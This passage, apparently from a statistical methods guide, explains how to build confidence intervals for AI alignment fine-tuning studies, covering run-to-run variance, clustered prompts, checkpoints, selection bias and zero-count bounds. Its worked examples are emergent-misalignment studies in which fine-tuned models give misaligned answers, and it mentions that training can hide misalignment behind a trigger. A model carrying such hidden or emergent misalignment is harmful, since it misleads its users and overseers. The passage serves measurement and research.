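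The 53% figure doesn't carry over directly to alignment studies. In the simulation, neither recipe did consistently better on particular items, so the error that the item-only interval included and the error it omitted both came from individual runs, and both shrank at the same rate as the number of runs grew. In an alignment study, the intervention usually affects some prompts more than others, and more runs don't reduce the error from that variation. The omitted run variance therefore becomes a smaller part of the total as runs are added. In the invented study, this raises the coverage of the prompt-level interval from 79% with four runs per recipe to about 91% with 20, although few alignment studies have that many runs.

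The simulation used one kind of score and one test size, and gave both recipes the same run SD. It usually set the correlation between runs' per-question correctness to 0.8, a value from image models. For the 25 BERT models, this correlation was 0.39 to 0.70, depending on the task. If it is typically lower for language models than for image models, two-level intervals with very few runs may undercover somewhat less than they did in the simulation.

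### Combining two standard errors

Knopov and Shvai recommend Welch's interval over the bootstrap when there are three runs or fewer. In a crossed design, though, Welch's interval applies only to the prompts used. *Two-way clustered standard errors* offer a way to add the prompts without resampling. They allow two scores to be related whenever they share a run or a prompt, as *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) explains. In a crossed training study, the variance is

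$$V = V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{prompt}} - V_{\text{residual}}$$

Here V_run and V_prompt are the squared standard errors from the spread between runs and the spread between prompts. Both include the residual noise, so the formula subtracts it once. For the invented study without the runs' quirks, the total is 0.00133 + 0.00088 − 0.00008 = 0.00213, the same as before.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns against confusing this method with clustering by the combination of two factors. In a training study, clustering by the combination would treat each pair of run and prompt as a separate cluster, so it would miss the random variation shared by all results from the same run and by all results for the same prompt.

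With few runs, the interval also needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. Extending the approximation behind Welch's interval gives

$$\nu \approx \frac{V^2}{V_{\text{run}}^2/\nu_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{prompt}}^2/(P-1)}$$

where ν_run is the number of degrees of freedom from the runs alone. For the invented study, ν is about 15 and the multiplier is 2.14, so the interval becomes −0.019 to 0.179 instead of −0.010 to 0.170.

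No one seems to have tested this multiplier on language models. But Knopov and Shvai note that radiology has the same problem, because several doctors read the same scans. Statisticians there have treated both doctors and scans as random samples since the 1990s.

Readers can apply the formula to published results, and leaving out the subtraction only makes the interval somewhat too wide. In Han's Korean study, the standard errors are about 0.6 points from the question templates and 0.3 points from the runs, which combine to about 0.67. The 95% interval for the 2.34-point effect of training on rewritten answers is then roughly 1.0 to 3.7 points, so the effect probably holds for new runs and new questions of the same kind.

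The result for the insecure-code study is less clear. Drake and Eberstadt's interval over eight questions implies a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the four pairs of runs give 1.26. The combined interval is about −0.9 to 7.6 points, only slightly wider than the −0.7 to 7.3 from the runs alone. The standard error rises by almost half, but its multiplier falls from 3.18 to 2.26 because the standard error is no longer estimated from only four numbers. As before, the negative part of the interval isn't believable.

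### Clusters of related prompts

All these methods assume that the prompts are independent draws. If the prompts come in families, such as translations of one scenario, the analyst should treat each family as one unit. In the two-level bootstrap, that means drawing whole families in step 2, as Bonás and colleagues did with their scenarios.

Miller gives a formula for the standard error when the study compares two finished models on clustered questions. If d_ci is the difference between the models' scores on question i of cluster c, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of questions, then

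$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{ci}-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster, and the formula then squares the total. If the deviations tend to have the same sign, they accumulate and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the standard error is close to the one from the ordinary formula.

Miller calculated clustered standard errors for single models on three tests. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has each mathematics problem in many languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The adjustment may be smaller when models are compared, because the difficulty they share cancels out. Clustering then matters only if the difference between the models' scores tends to be similar across questions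 about the same passage.

For a difference between recipes, one can average each recipe's scores over its runs and then apply the formula. The square of the result is used as V_prompt above, with the number of clusters in place of P.

Sometimes researchers don't know which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), then estimate performance with a model that accounts for the groups. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this method reduced the average error of their estimates by 4–73%.

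### Few clusters and random signs

Miller's formula is accurate only with many clusters. If the clusters are equal in size and their average differences are normally distributed, a 95% interval that uses 1.96 contains the true value about 85% of the time with five clusters, 89% with eight, 93% with 20 and 94% with 40. Drake and Eberstadt's interval over eight questions probably falls short by a similar amount, even if it is taken to describe only the models they trained. The simplest fix is a t-interval over the cluster averages.

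Economists often use another method, the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed in 2008. For two finished models and equal-sized clusters, it works as follows:

1. Average the difference between the models within each cluster. Divide the mean of these averages by its standard error.
2. Multiply each cluster's average by a random sign, +1 or −1, and recalculate the ratio.
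3. Repeat for many sign patterns, or for all of them if there are few clusters. The p-value is the share of patterns in which the ratio is at least as large, in either direction, as the real one.
4. For an interval, subtract a hypothetical effect from every cluster's average and repeat the test. The interval contains all the hypothetical effects that the test doesn't reject.

Random signs failed in the tax study because each sign multiplied both the proxy and the residual, so it cancelled out of their product. Here each cluster's average enters the estimate only once, so changing its sign changes the estimate.

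The method can also work with very few clusters. If there is no effect, and each cluster's average is as likely to be +3 points as −3, and likewise for any other size, then every sign pattern is equally likely. Comparing the real result with all the patterns is therefore an exact test, the same one as for matched pairs of runs. It can't reach p < 0.05 with five clusters, but the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.031 with six and 0.008 with eight.

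Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021) used this link to explain why the method works in economic data with few clusters. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), their analysis suggests that validity requires the clusters to have similar distributions of the explanatory variables. This condition is hard to meet in economics, where regions or firms may differ in many ways. A crossed training study can meet it by design, because the recipe is the only explanatory variable and all families have the same mix of the two recipes if they have the same number of prompts.

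The method fails when a few clusters dominate. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the version with random signs is invalid, even with unlimited data, when extreme clusters are so common that the variance of the cluster totals is infinite. The method could fail in a similar way on a test set where most of the prompts come from one scenario family.

Flipping signs by prompt family doesn't account for variation between training runs. An analyst with few runs and few families can use the combined standard error, but the multiplier that converts it into a confidence interval is only approximate.

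### Mixed-effects and Bayesian models

An alternative to resampling is to model each source of variation explicitly. A *mixed-effects model* for the rate of bad answers might be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{recipe} + \text{run} + \text{prompt} + (\text{recipe} \times \text{prompt}) + (\text{run} \times \text{prompt})$$

where p is the probability that an answer is bad. The recipe's contribution is a fixed unknown number. The model treats the other terms as random draws, usually from bell curves, and estimates how much each one varies. It counts the residual only once, copes with missing answers, and can include further terms for prompt families or judges. The recipe's contribution is on the log-odds scale, so the analyst has to convert it back into a difference in rates.

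Owen considers this approach more principled than resampling, but hard to apply to commercial data such as film ratings, where most customers have rated only a few films. Training studies usually have small, complete tables, so the model is much easier to fit. His other concern, that the real variation may not follow the assumed shape, is more serious for these studies. For example, a bell curve describes the insecure-code runs poorly.

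With few runs, standard software may estimate the variance between runs as exactly zero, which turns the interval into a prompt-level interval without any warning. If the true run variance equals the residual variance of a single run's average, the usual estimate would be zero about 26% of the time with three runs per recipe.

A *Bayesian hierarchical model* has the same structure but adds a prior distribution for each unknown SD. The interval then averages over all plausible values of the run SD instead of relying on one estimate, which might be zero. With two or three runs, the prior strongly affects the interval's width, so researchers should report how much the interval changes under other reasonable priors.

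### Choosing a method

The cut-offs in this table are rough, and "families" means single prompts when the prompts are unrelated.

| Design | Runs and families | Suitable interval | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finished models, same prompts | 40 or more families | Miller's paired, clustered interval | does not cover new runs |
| Two finished models, same prompts | 6 to 40 families | t-interval over families, or wild cluster bootstrap | a few families dominate |
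| Fresh prompts for every run | 3 or more runs per recipe | Welch's interval over runs | very wide with few runs; misses rare kinds of run |
| Crossed | 2 to 4 runs per recipe, 8 or more families | combined standard error with a t multiplier | multiplier untested on language models; misses rare kinds of run |
| Crossed | 5 or more runs per recipe, 20 or more families | two-level bootstrap over runs and families | too wide when residual noise dominates; too narrow when runs agree closely on each prompt |
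| Crossed, with missing answers or several judges | 5 or more runs per recipe, or good prior information | mixed-effects or Bayesian model | run variance estimated as zero; wrong assumed shape |
| Several training stages, each with its own seeds | count only runs of the first stage that the recipes repeat | average over later stages, then use the matching row above | one first-stage run gives no estimate of its variation |

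## Can checkpoints from the same run count as separate evidence?

Researchers who can't afford more training runs can usually save more checkpoints, since each one takes only storage and testing time. These checkpoints can look like a large sample. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 checkpoints, but they came from only 30 runs. Each combination of model and training data had 25 checkpoints from five independent runs, so a claim about one combination rests on those five runs.

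### Why neighbouring checkpoints agree

Each checkpoint is the previous one after some further training. Late in a run the learning rate is usually low, so the weights and the model's behaviour change little between checkpoints. The checkpoints also share the run's earlier training. If an unusual order of examples made a model misbehave more than is typical for its recipe, later checkpoints probably will too.

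We can write the score of run r at step t as

$$y_{rt} = \mu_t + a_r + w_{rt}$$

where μ_t is the recipe's average at that step, a_r is a lasting difference between this run and that average, and w_rt is a temporary fluctuation. Suppose the fluctuations at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, which fades geometrically to 0.64 two checkpoints apart, 0.51 three apart and so on. Then n checkpoints carry as much information about the run's own average as

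$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)0.8^k}$$

independent ones. For ten checkpoints the denominator is 5.43, so they are worth about 1.8. Saving checkpoints twice as often over the same stretch of training hardly helps, because neighbours become more alike. Twenty checkpoints with a correlation of 0.89 between neighbours are still worth fewer than two.

An analyst who treats the ten checkpoints as independent divides the standard deviation by √10 when √1.8 would be correct. That standard deviation is also too small, typically about 71% of the true value, because the ten scores are similar to one another. Together, these errors make the standard error about 3.3 times too small.

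Even a correct interval for this run's average leaves out the spread between runs, because a_r is the same in all ten checkpoints. Suppose the SD of a_r is five percentage points and the SD of the fluctuations is two. The standard error for the recipe's average is then:

| Data | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 run, final checkpoint | 5.4 |
| 1 run, average of 10 checkpoints | 5.2 |
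| 1 run, fluctuations averaged out completely | 5.0 |
| 4 runs, final checkpoint of each | 2.7 |
| 4 runs, average of 10 checkpoints each | 2.6 |

### How much do scores fluctuate between checkpoints?

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured these fluctuations in OLMo 2, a family of openly documented language models. They tested four models at their last 30 checkpoints, which were 1,000 training steps apart. The table gives the SD of the scores as a percentage of their average.

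| Test | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |

The small model's percentages on programming and mathematics are probably large partly because it scores low there, and the same absolute fluctuation is a larger share of a low score.

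Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also had scores that varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. They therefore recommend using the standard deviation of scores across late checkpoints instead of retraining, which takes more compute.

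This seems reasonable for deciding which tests are noisy, but it doesn't give the run SD that an interval needs. A high correlation shows that the two SDs rise and fall together across tests, but one could still be three times the other. The models were also trained from scratch and tested on capabilities. In the insecure-code study, late checkpoints of the one model that was no worse than its control probably wouldn't have shown what the other seeds produced.

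Some of the movement in a training curve is sampling noise. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, the scores of fixed checkpoints had standard deviations of up to 1.2 points from answer sampling alone, so a one-point dip between two checkpoints could easily occur without any change in the model.

Checkpoints in a training curve also share an error, because they are all tested on the same questions. As Wang points out, the curve therefore shows none of the noise from the choice of questions. Two curves could be smooth and well separated and still rank in the opposite order on a new set of questions.

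Wang's example compares the scores of two models, trained from the same starting checkpoint, on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test. With one answer per task, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. Five independent measurements would have raised it to about 3.8, so most of the noise was probably independent between checkpoints, as noise from sampling answers is. A difference of 3.5 standard errors is good evidence that these two training runs led to different abilities. But each recipe was run only once, so it is weak evidence that the recipes would differ again.

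### What to resample

For a claim about recipes, the analyst should resample whole runs, keeping each run's checkpoints together. The two-level bootstrap does this by including a drawn run's answers at every checkpoint and using the same drawn prompts throughout. If the analyst instead treated ten checkpoints from each of the four runs in the example above as 40 separate observations, the interval for the recipe's average would typically be about 3.5 times too narrow and would contain the true value less than half the time.

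Several checkpoints per run do help us measure change during training, because a_r cancels when we subtract one checkpoint's score from another's in the same run. Fraser and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about whether longer fine-tuning makes a model more harmful. In their own experiments with ordinary instruction data, average harmfulness either rose or stayed level after the first pass through the data. To estimate such a change, one could subtract each run's score after one pass from its score after five passes, then compute a t-interval from the differences for the five runs.

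The tax study's moving-block bootstrap can be used on blocks of neighbouring checkpoints, but only for questions about a single run, such as its average behaviour once training has levelled off. It doesn't work while the behaviour is still rising or falling, because resampling could put a late block before an early one. Even where the behaviour is level, there are rarely enough checkpoints. The rule of thumb that gave blocks of 19 quarters for the tax data gives blocks of about 12 for 30 checkpoints, so the run would contain only two and a half blocks.

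Averaging late checkpoints is a simpler way to reduce noise. Heineman and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the training dataset that produced the better of two small models also produced the better large model. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both sizes raised this rate from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average score over 30 tests. On most individual tests the rate changed by less than a percentage point, and on a few it fell. This modest benefit is unsurprising because, as they acknowledge, averaging removes only one of several sources of noise.

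Averaging also changes what the study estimates, from the behaviour of the final model to typical behaviour over the last part of training. A company that plans to release the final checkpoint would do better to test that checkpoint on more prompts.

### Bands around a training curve

Many alignment studies plot behaviour throughout training. These plots resemble impulse responses in macroeconomics, with training steps in place of quarters and an intervention in place of a tax cut. In both fields, researchers usually compute an interval at each point and join the ends to form a band.

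This is a *pointwise band*. Each interval has 95% coverage for its own step, which is enough for a question about one step chosen in advance. A *simultaneous band* is meant to contain the entire true curve in 95% of studies. Researchers need a simultaneous band when they search the curve for something, such as the first step at which an intervention has an effect. If the errors at 20 checkpoints were independent, 20 pointwise intervals would all contain the true values only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring checkpoints, they would all do so a little over half the time.

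Economists have often used pointwise bands too. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Local Projection Inference is Simpler and More Robust Than You Think*, state that their intervals are for individual horizons. Lütkepohl, Staszewska-Bystrova and Winker (2018), in *Constructing Joint Confidence Bands for Impulse Response Functions of VAR Models*, review the alternatives. One of them, the *sup-t band*, uses the largest standardised deviation along the curve. For the difference between two recipes, it would work like this:

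1. Resample whole runs and prompts, and recompute the difference at every checkpoint. Repeat thousands of times.
2. At each checkpoint, calculate the SD of the resampled differences.
3. In each resample, measure how far the new curve is from the original one at every checkpoint, divide each gap by that checkpoint's SD, and record the largest result, ignoring signs.
4. Find the value q that 95% of these maxima don't exceed.
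5. Draw the band q SDs either side of the original curve.

For 20 checkpoints with normally distributed errors, q lies between 1.96, its value when the errors are perfectly correlated, and 3.02, its value when they are independent. A correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring checkpoints gives about 2.9. When most of the error comes from lasting differences between runs, q is closer to 1.96, and the simultaneous band is only slightly wider than the pointwise one.

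Lütkepohl, Staszewska-Bystrova and Winker (2013), in *Comparison of Methods for Constructing Joint Confidence Bands for Impulse Response Functions*, simulated economies with two variables and known effects. With 100 periods of data, bands made by joining the 90% intervals for each horizon contained the whole true path only 55–87% of the time, depending on the economy and the variable. A Bonferroni correction for the number of horizons raised coverage to 89–99%. Trimming the Bonferroni band until it held exactly 90% of the resampled paths made it narrower and gave coverage of 82–95%.

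They also tried a band based on the largest deviation, but divided each resample's errors by standard errors from that same resample. Its coverage was at least 85%, but in one case it was 28 times as wide as the Bonferroni band. The effects in that case had almost vanished at long horizons, so some standard errors were close to zero and the ratios became very large. The same could happen in a training study at early checkpoints, before misbehaviour appears in any run. The steps above are less vulnerable because they calculate one SD per checkpoint from all the resamples. According to the 2018 review, simulations of this version gave much narrower bands than Bonferroni's, though coverage could be too low when shocks faded slowly.

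Bruder and Wolf (2018), in *Balanced Bootstrap Joint Confidence Bands for Structural Impulse Response Functions*, convert each error into its percentile among the resampled errors at the same horizon, instead of dividing it by a standard error. They then use the largest percentile in each resample. In large samples, this makes the band equally likely to miss the true value at each horizon. Without that property, a band could achieve its coverage by being very wide at most horizons and too narrow at the one readers care about. The method's coverage was also inaccurate in very small samples.

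None of these bootstraps can be trusted with three to five runs, for the same reasons that a percentile interval can't. The 2018 review suggests Bonferroni bands as the safer choice in very small samples, and an analyst can build one from t-intervals. But the band gets much wider as the number of checkpoints grows. With five runs, the multiplier for a recipe's average rises from 2.8 for one checkpoint to 4.6 for five checkpoints and 6.8 for 20. With three runs, the corresponding multipliers are 4.3, 9.9 and 20.

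It therefore helps to choose a few checkpoints in advance, or to reduce each run's curve to one number. For example, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that models that have lost their alignment regain it faster than they first acquired it. One could test that claim by counting the steps each run takes to reach a set score the first time and the second time. An ordinary t-interval for the difference between the two counts would then be enough.

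### Choosing what to report after seeing the scores

Suppose ten late checkpoints all have a true rate of bad answers of 10%, and a researcher samples 400 answers from each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, so the best-looking checkpoint would appear to have a rate of about 7.7%. A 95% interval around the selected rate would contain the true one about 78% of the time, even if the standard error were known exactly. If the researcher picks the best checkpoint for a new method but uses the final checkpoint for the baseline, a method with no effect will seem to lower the rate by about 2.3 points on average.

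Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for exceptions of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would teach the advice equally well but cause less misalignment elsewhere. Among pairs of runs in which the better-aligned run also had the lower training loss, they searched for the pair with the largest gap in alignment. The gap shrank steadily as they tested the models on more answers, which suggests that much of it was noise. They concluded that no schedule had made a meaningful difference.

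A threshold for accepting improvements has a similar effect. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate, from 693 runs of unchanged training code, that a check using one seed would accept about one in seven useless changes. At that rate, someone who tries ten useless changes has a 79% chance of getting at least one accepted.

**Fixing the selection rule in advance**, such as always using the last checkpoint, prevents the problem. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* tested all six of its repeat runs at step 2,000, the same step as its published runs, so the new scores couldn't influence the choice. A rule can also depend on separate data. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, because for some models the validation loss later rose by up to 15%. Selecting this way doesn't bias the test scores, but the rule becomes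 part of the recipe, and every run of both recipes should follow it.

Measuring the best run again on fresh prompts removes the measurement luck from its score, but not the luck of the training run. Suppose a recipe's run SD is five points and each measurement has a standard error of 1.5 points. The best-scoring of three runs will appear, on average, 4.4 points better than the recipe's average. On fresh prompts, it will still be about 4.1 points better, because most of its advantage comes from real differences between the runs. The new score is an unbiased estimate for that model, but a claim about the recipe needs the scores of all three runs.

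When there are no spare prompts, the analyst can **repeat the choice inside every resample**. This means choosing the best checkpoint again using only the drawn prompts, then scoring it on the prompts that the resample left out, about 37% of them. Scoring it on the drawn prompts would add the selection bias a second time, as in the example with 150 methods. The average of the left-out scores has almost none of this bias, but their spread probably overstates the uncertainty because each score uses so few prompts. If the claim is about recipes, the analyst must also resample whole runs and choose a checkpoint from each by the same rule.

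Sometimes the best score from several runs is the right quantity to estimate, for instance when a developer always trains several models and releases the best. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) gives confidence bands for this score, to compare models fairly when researchers have tried many training settings. If F(x) is the share of runs that score x or less, the best of k runs scores x or less with probability F(x)ᵏ. The median score for the best of three is therefore the 79th percentile of single runs. The method puts a simultaneous band around F and converts it into a band for the best score at every k. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so with three to five runs the band would be very wide.

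## What if the behaviour is rare, or only some runs go wrong?

A bootstrap can only resample values in the data. If none of a study's answers is bad, every resample has a rate of 0%, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The textbook interval has the same problem, because its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when the measured rate p is zero. Safety interventions are often meant to bring the rate to zero, so researchers need another way to calculate the remaining uncertainty.

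### An upper bound for zero

Suppose each answer is bad with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no bad answers among n is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of studies would have found at least one bad answer. The approximation 3/n is called the *rule of three*, and medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. With ten answers, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends instead a formula that also works for other confidence levels, such as 99%, where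 the bound is about 4.6/n.

The same method works when there are a few bad answers. The upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed count or fewer, and the lower end is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of seeing that count or more. In Drake and Eberstadt's study, one of the models trained on secure code gave one bad answer out of 800. The exact interval for its rate is 0.003% to 0.69%, but the percentile bootstrap gives 0% to 0.38%.

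### Zero out of how many?

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) first found a few directions along which the internal activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct differ when a prompt describes the speaker as reckless instead of careful. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the activations' components along those directions at three layers. When tested without the removal, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for a model fine-tuned normally and 27.5% for one fine-tuned with random directions removed instead.

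The 0.0% result comes from three seeds with 700 answers each, and its published interval has zero width. By the paper's sampling plan, each trained model answered eight standard questions 50 times each and 75 other prompts four times each, so 1,200 of the 2,100 answers are to the same eight questions. Nadaf treats each prompt and its paraphrases as one cluster.

The upper bound depends on what we count:

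| Unit | Number with no misaligned answer | 95% upper bound | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2,100 | 0.14% | the rate of misaligned answers from these three models to these prompts |
| Prompt cluster | 83 | 3.5% | the chance that a new cluster gets any misaligned answer from these three models |
| Run | 3 | 63% | the chance that a new run gives any misaligned answer in this test |

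Each bound is correct for its own quantity. The first bound requires no assumption about how similar the prompts are, because a fixed model's separately sampled answers to a fixed prompt are independent. But it weights each prompt by its number of answers. If every cluster counts equally, as in the 27.7% figure, the bound rises to 0.30%, because most clusters received only 12 answers in total.

The second bound requires the 83 clusters to be roughly a random sample of the prompts we care about. It is also a safe upper bound on the average rate for new prompts, since a prompt's rate can't exceed its chance of producing at least one misaligned answer, but it may be much too high. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* calculates how many independent observations a clustered sample is equivalent to by dividing p(1 − p) by the estimated variance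 of the rate p. For the models trained without the intervention, Nadaf's interval of 21.3% to 34.6% implies that the 2,100 answers were equivalent to about 170 independent ones. If that also held after the intervention, the upper bound on the average rate would be 1.7%. The data can't confirm this, because there are no misaligned answers to show how strongly they cluster, and rare misbehaviour could easily be confined to a few unusual prompts.

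The third bound is so high because three clean runs are weak evidence about a fourth. If 63% of runs went wrong, a study with three runs would still see no bad runs 5% of the time. Nadaf also tried three variants of the intervention, apparently with one run each. Two had no misaligned answers. The third trained for twice as long and had a rate of 0.024%, which is what a single misaligned answer to one of the eight standard questions would give. If we treat all six runs as repeats of one recipe and ignore that single answer, the bound falls to 39%, but this assumes the changes to the intervention don't matter.

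The uncertainty about the zero has little influence on the estimated effect. A bootstrap of the difference gives a drop of 21 to 35 percentage points, which is simply the interval for the untreated models. We can add the missing uncertainty by combining the distances from the two estimates to the ends of their intervals. The two-sided exact interval for 0 of 83 clusters ends at 4.3%, so the smallest plausible drop is

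$$27.7 - \sqrt{(27.7-21.3)^2 + 4.3^2} \approx 20 \text{ points}$$

The intervention therefore clearly had a large effect in these runs. But the claim that it *prevents* misalignment depends on the upper bound. Even a rate of 0.14% would mean 1,400 misaligned answers in a million.

The intervention also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The share of reckless answers to financial questions fell from 90% to 0%, based on 236 answers. In a variant trained on advice about extreme sports, the share was also 0%, but this came from only five answers, so the upper confidence bound on the share is 45%. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray a bad character at all.

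### A zero also depends on the test

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a study finds no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In an alignment study, the thoroughness of the search depends on the judge and the prompts.

If the judge flags only 60% of misaligned answers, the bound of 0.14% applies to the rate of flagged answers, and the bound on the true rate is 0.14/0.6, or about 0.24%. The choice of prompts may matter more, because sampling more answers to ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Nadaf notes that training can hide misalignment behind a trigger in this way.

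A continuous score can be more informative when the rate is close to zero. The judge in Nadaf's study rated alignment from 0 to 100, and coherent answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. For the untreated models, more than four-fifths of the scores were either 20 or 30, so the rate depended heavily on which of the two the judge gave. The average score is less sensitive to this. The intervention raised it by 59 points (interval 57 to 62), and it rose in every cluster, so the rate of zero doesn't seem to be an artefact of the threshold.

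Nadaf's main measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. It can show a change even when the model never gives the misaligned answer in a sample of ordinary size. But it can't replace a bound on the rate of bad answers, because a model with an excellent average score can still give a terrible answer once in a thousand attempts.

### Which interval works for low rates?

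The textbook interval and the percentile bootstrap both fail whenever a sample contains no bad answers. If the true rate is 1%, this happens in 37% of samples of 100 answers, so neither interval can have coverage above 63%. The table gives the exact coverage of 95% intervals in this case.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Textbook interval | 63% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 63% |
| Wilson interval | 92% |
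| Jeffreys interval | 98% |
| Exact interval | 98% |
| Percentile bootstrap with one good and one bad answer added to the data | over 99% |

Other researchers' simulations, including those in Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show the same pattern. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts and classifiers with 50–95% accuracy. For the more accurate classifiers, the textbook interval's coverage was often below 90% with fewer than 50 texts, and sometimes 60% or lower. The same study proposed the last method in the table, which is useful for scores that have no simple formula.

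The Wilson interval's coverage can fall somewhat below the stated level at particular rates, as it does here, but the interval is narrower than the exact one. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for success rates based on a few attempts, because it keeps a sensible width at 0% and 100%. The exact interval's coverage never falls below the stated level if the observations are independent, so it is safer for claiming that something is rare.

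The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution that gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and updates it with the data. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) notes that it performs well in small samples. With very few observations, however, the result depends heavily on the prior. After three clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a bad run is 44% with the Jeffreys prior and 53% with a uniform prior, compared with 63% for the exact method. An analyst who reports the lowest of these should explain why a very small chance of a bad run was likely before the study began.

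None of these formulas accounts for clustering by itself. When the rate is low but not zero, the analyst can replace the actual number of observations with the effective number. In a simulation with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts and a classifier with a 10% error rate, an interval similar to Wilson's, adjusted this way, contained the true rate 93% of the time. Reducing the effective number slightly further, to account for having only 20 people, raised this coverage to 95%.

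### Runs that fall into two groups

The rare event can also be a bad training run rather than a bad answer, and averages can hide this. In the insecure-code study, 75% of runs became misaligned, and the average effect in those runs was 4.42 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives the mean effect of 3.31 points. Another dataset could have the same mean effect by causing mild misalignment in every run or severe misalignment in a few.

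Four runs are too few to show whether there are two groups, but some studies of capabilities have trained enough models to see them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then continued its training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. When 10% of the data were questions, the models split into two groups. Some had close to 0% accuracy because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. With 5% questions, most of the models failed to learn the format, and with more than 20%, all 80 learned it.

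The two groups also appeared in the loss, which is continuous, so they weren't caused by accuracy marking each answer as right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that a rising average can mean more runs succeed, successful runs get better, or both. Reinitialising two layers is a much larger random change than a new seed normally makes, so ordinary fine-tuning runs may split into two groups less often.

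Differences in timing may explain some of these splits. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. Certain abilities appeared suddenly during training, when a model learned the attention patterns the task needed. If that moment varies between seeds, some runs can have an ability at a given checkpoint while others don't have it yet. A run that looks safe at that checkpoint might become misaligned later.

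### How often did approved recipes fail?

Choi and colleagues, who surveyed model cards and found almost no reports of repeat runs, also measured how often training fails. They fine-tuned nine models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to Qwen3-14B, to detect hallucinations. Given a question and an answer, the model had to decide whether the answer was made up. They trained each model on four sizes of training set, which gave 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. The seed determined which examples a run used, their order, and the initial values of any new weights.

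A run failed if its balanced accuracy on a fixed set of 500 examples was below 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on true and made-up answers, so guessing gives 0.50. Choi and colleagues set the highest acceptable failure rate at 10%.

One recipe, which trained RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples, had a mean score of 0.884 over 59 runs. Most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 failed, several of them with scores near 0.50. If the successful runs averaged 0.97, a 95% interval for the mean would be roughly 0.84 to 0.93. That interval is reasonable for the recipe's average, but hardly any run scored within it.

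Choi and colleagues then tested rules for approving recipes based on common summaries. They repeatedly split each recipe's runs at random, using 29 to decide whether to approve the recipe and the other 30 to check its failure rate. The table shows how many of the 36 recipes each rule approved, and how often an approved recipe failed in more than 10% of those 30 runs.

| Approve the recipe if | Approved from 5 runs | Approved from 59 runs | Approvals with too many failures among held-back runs |
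|---|---|---|---|
| the mean is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 48% |
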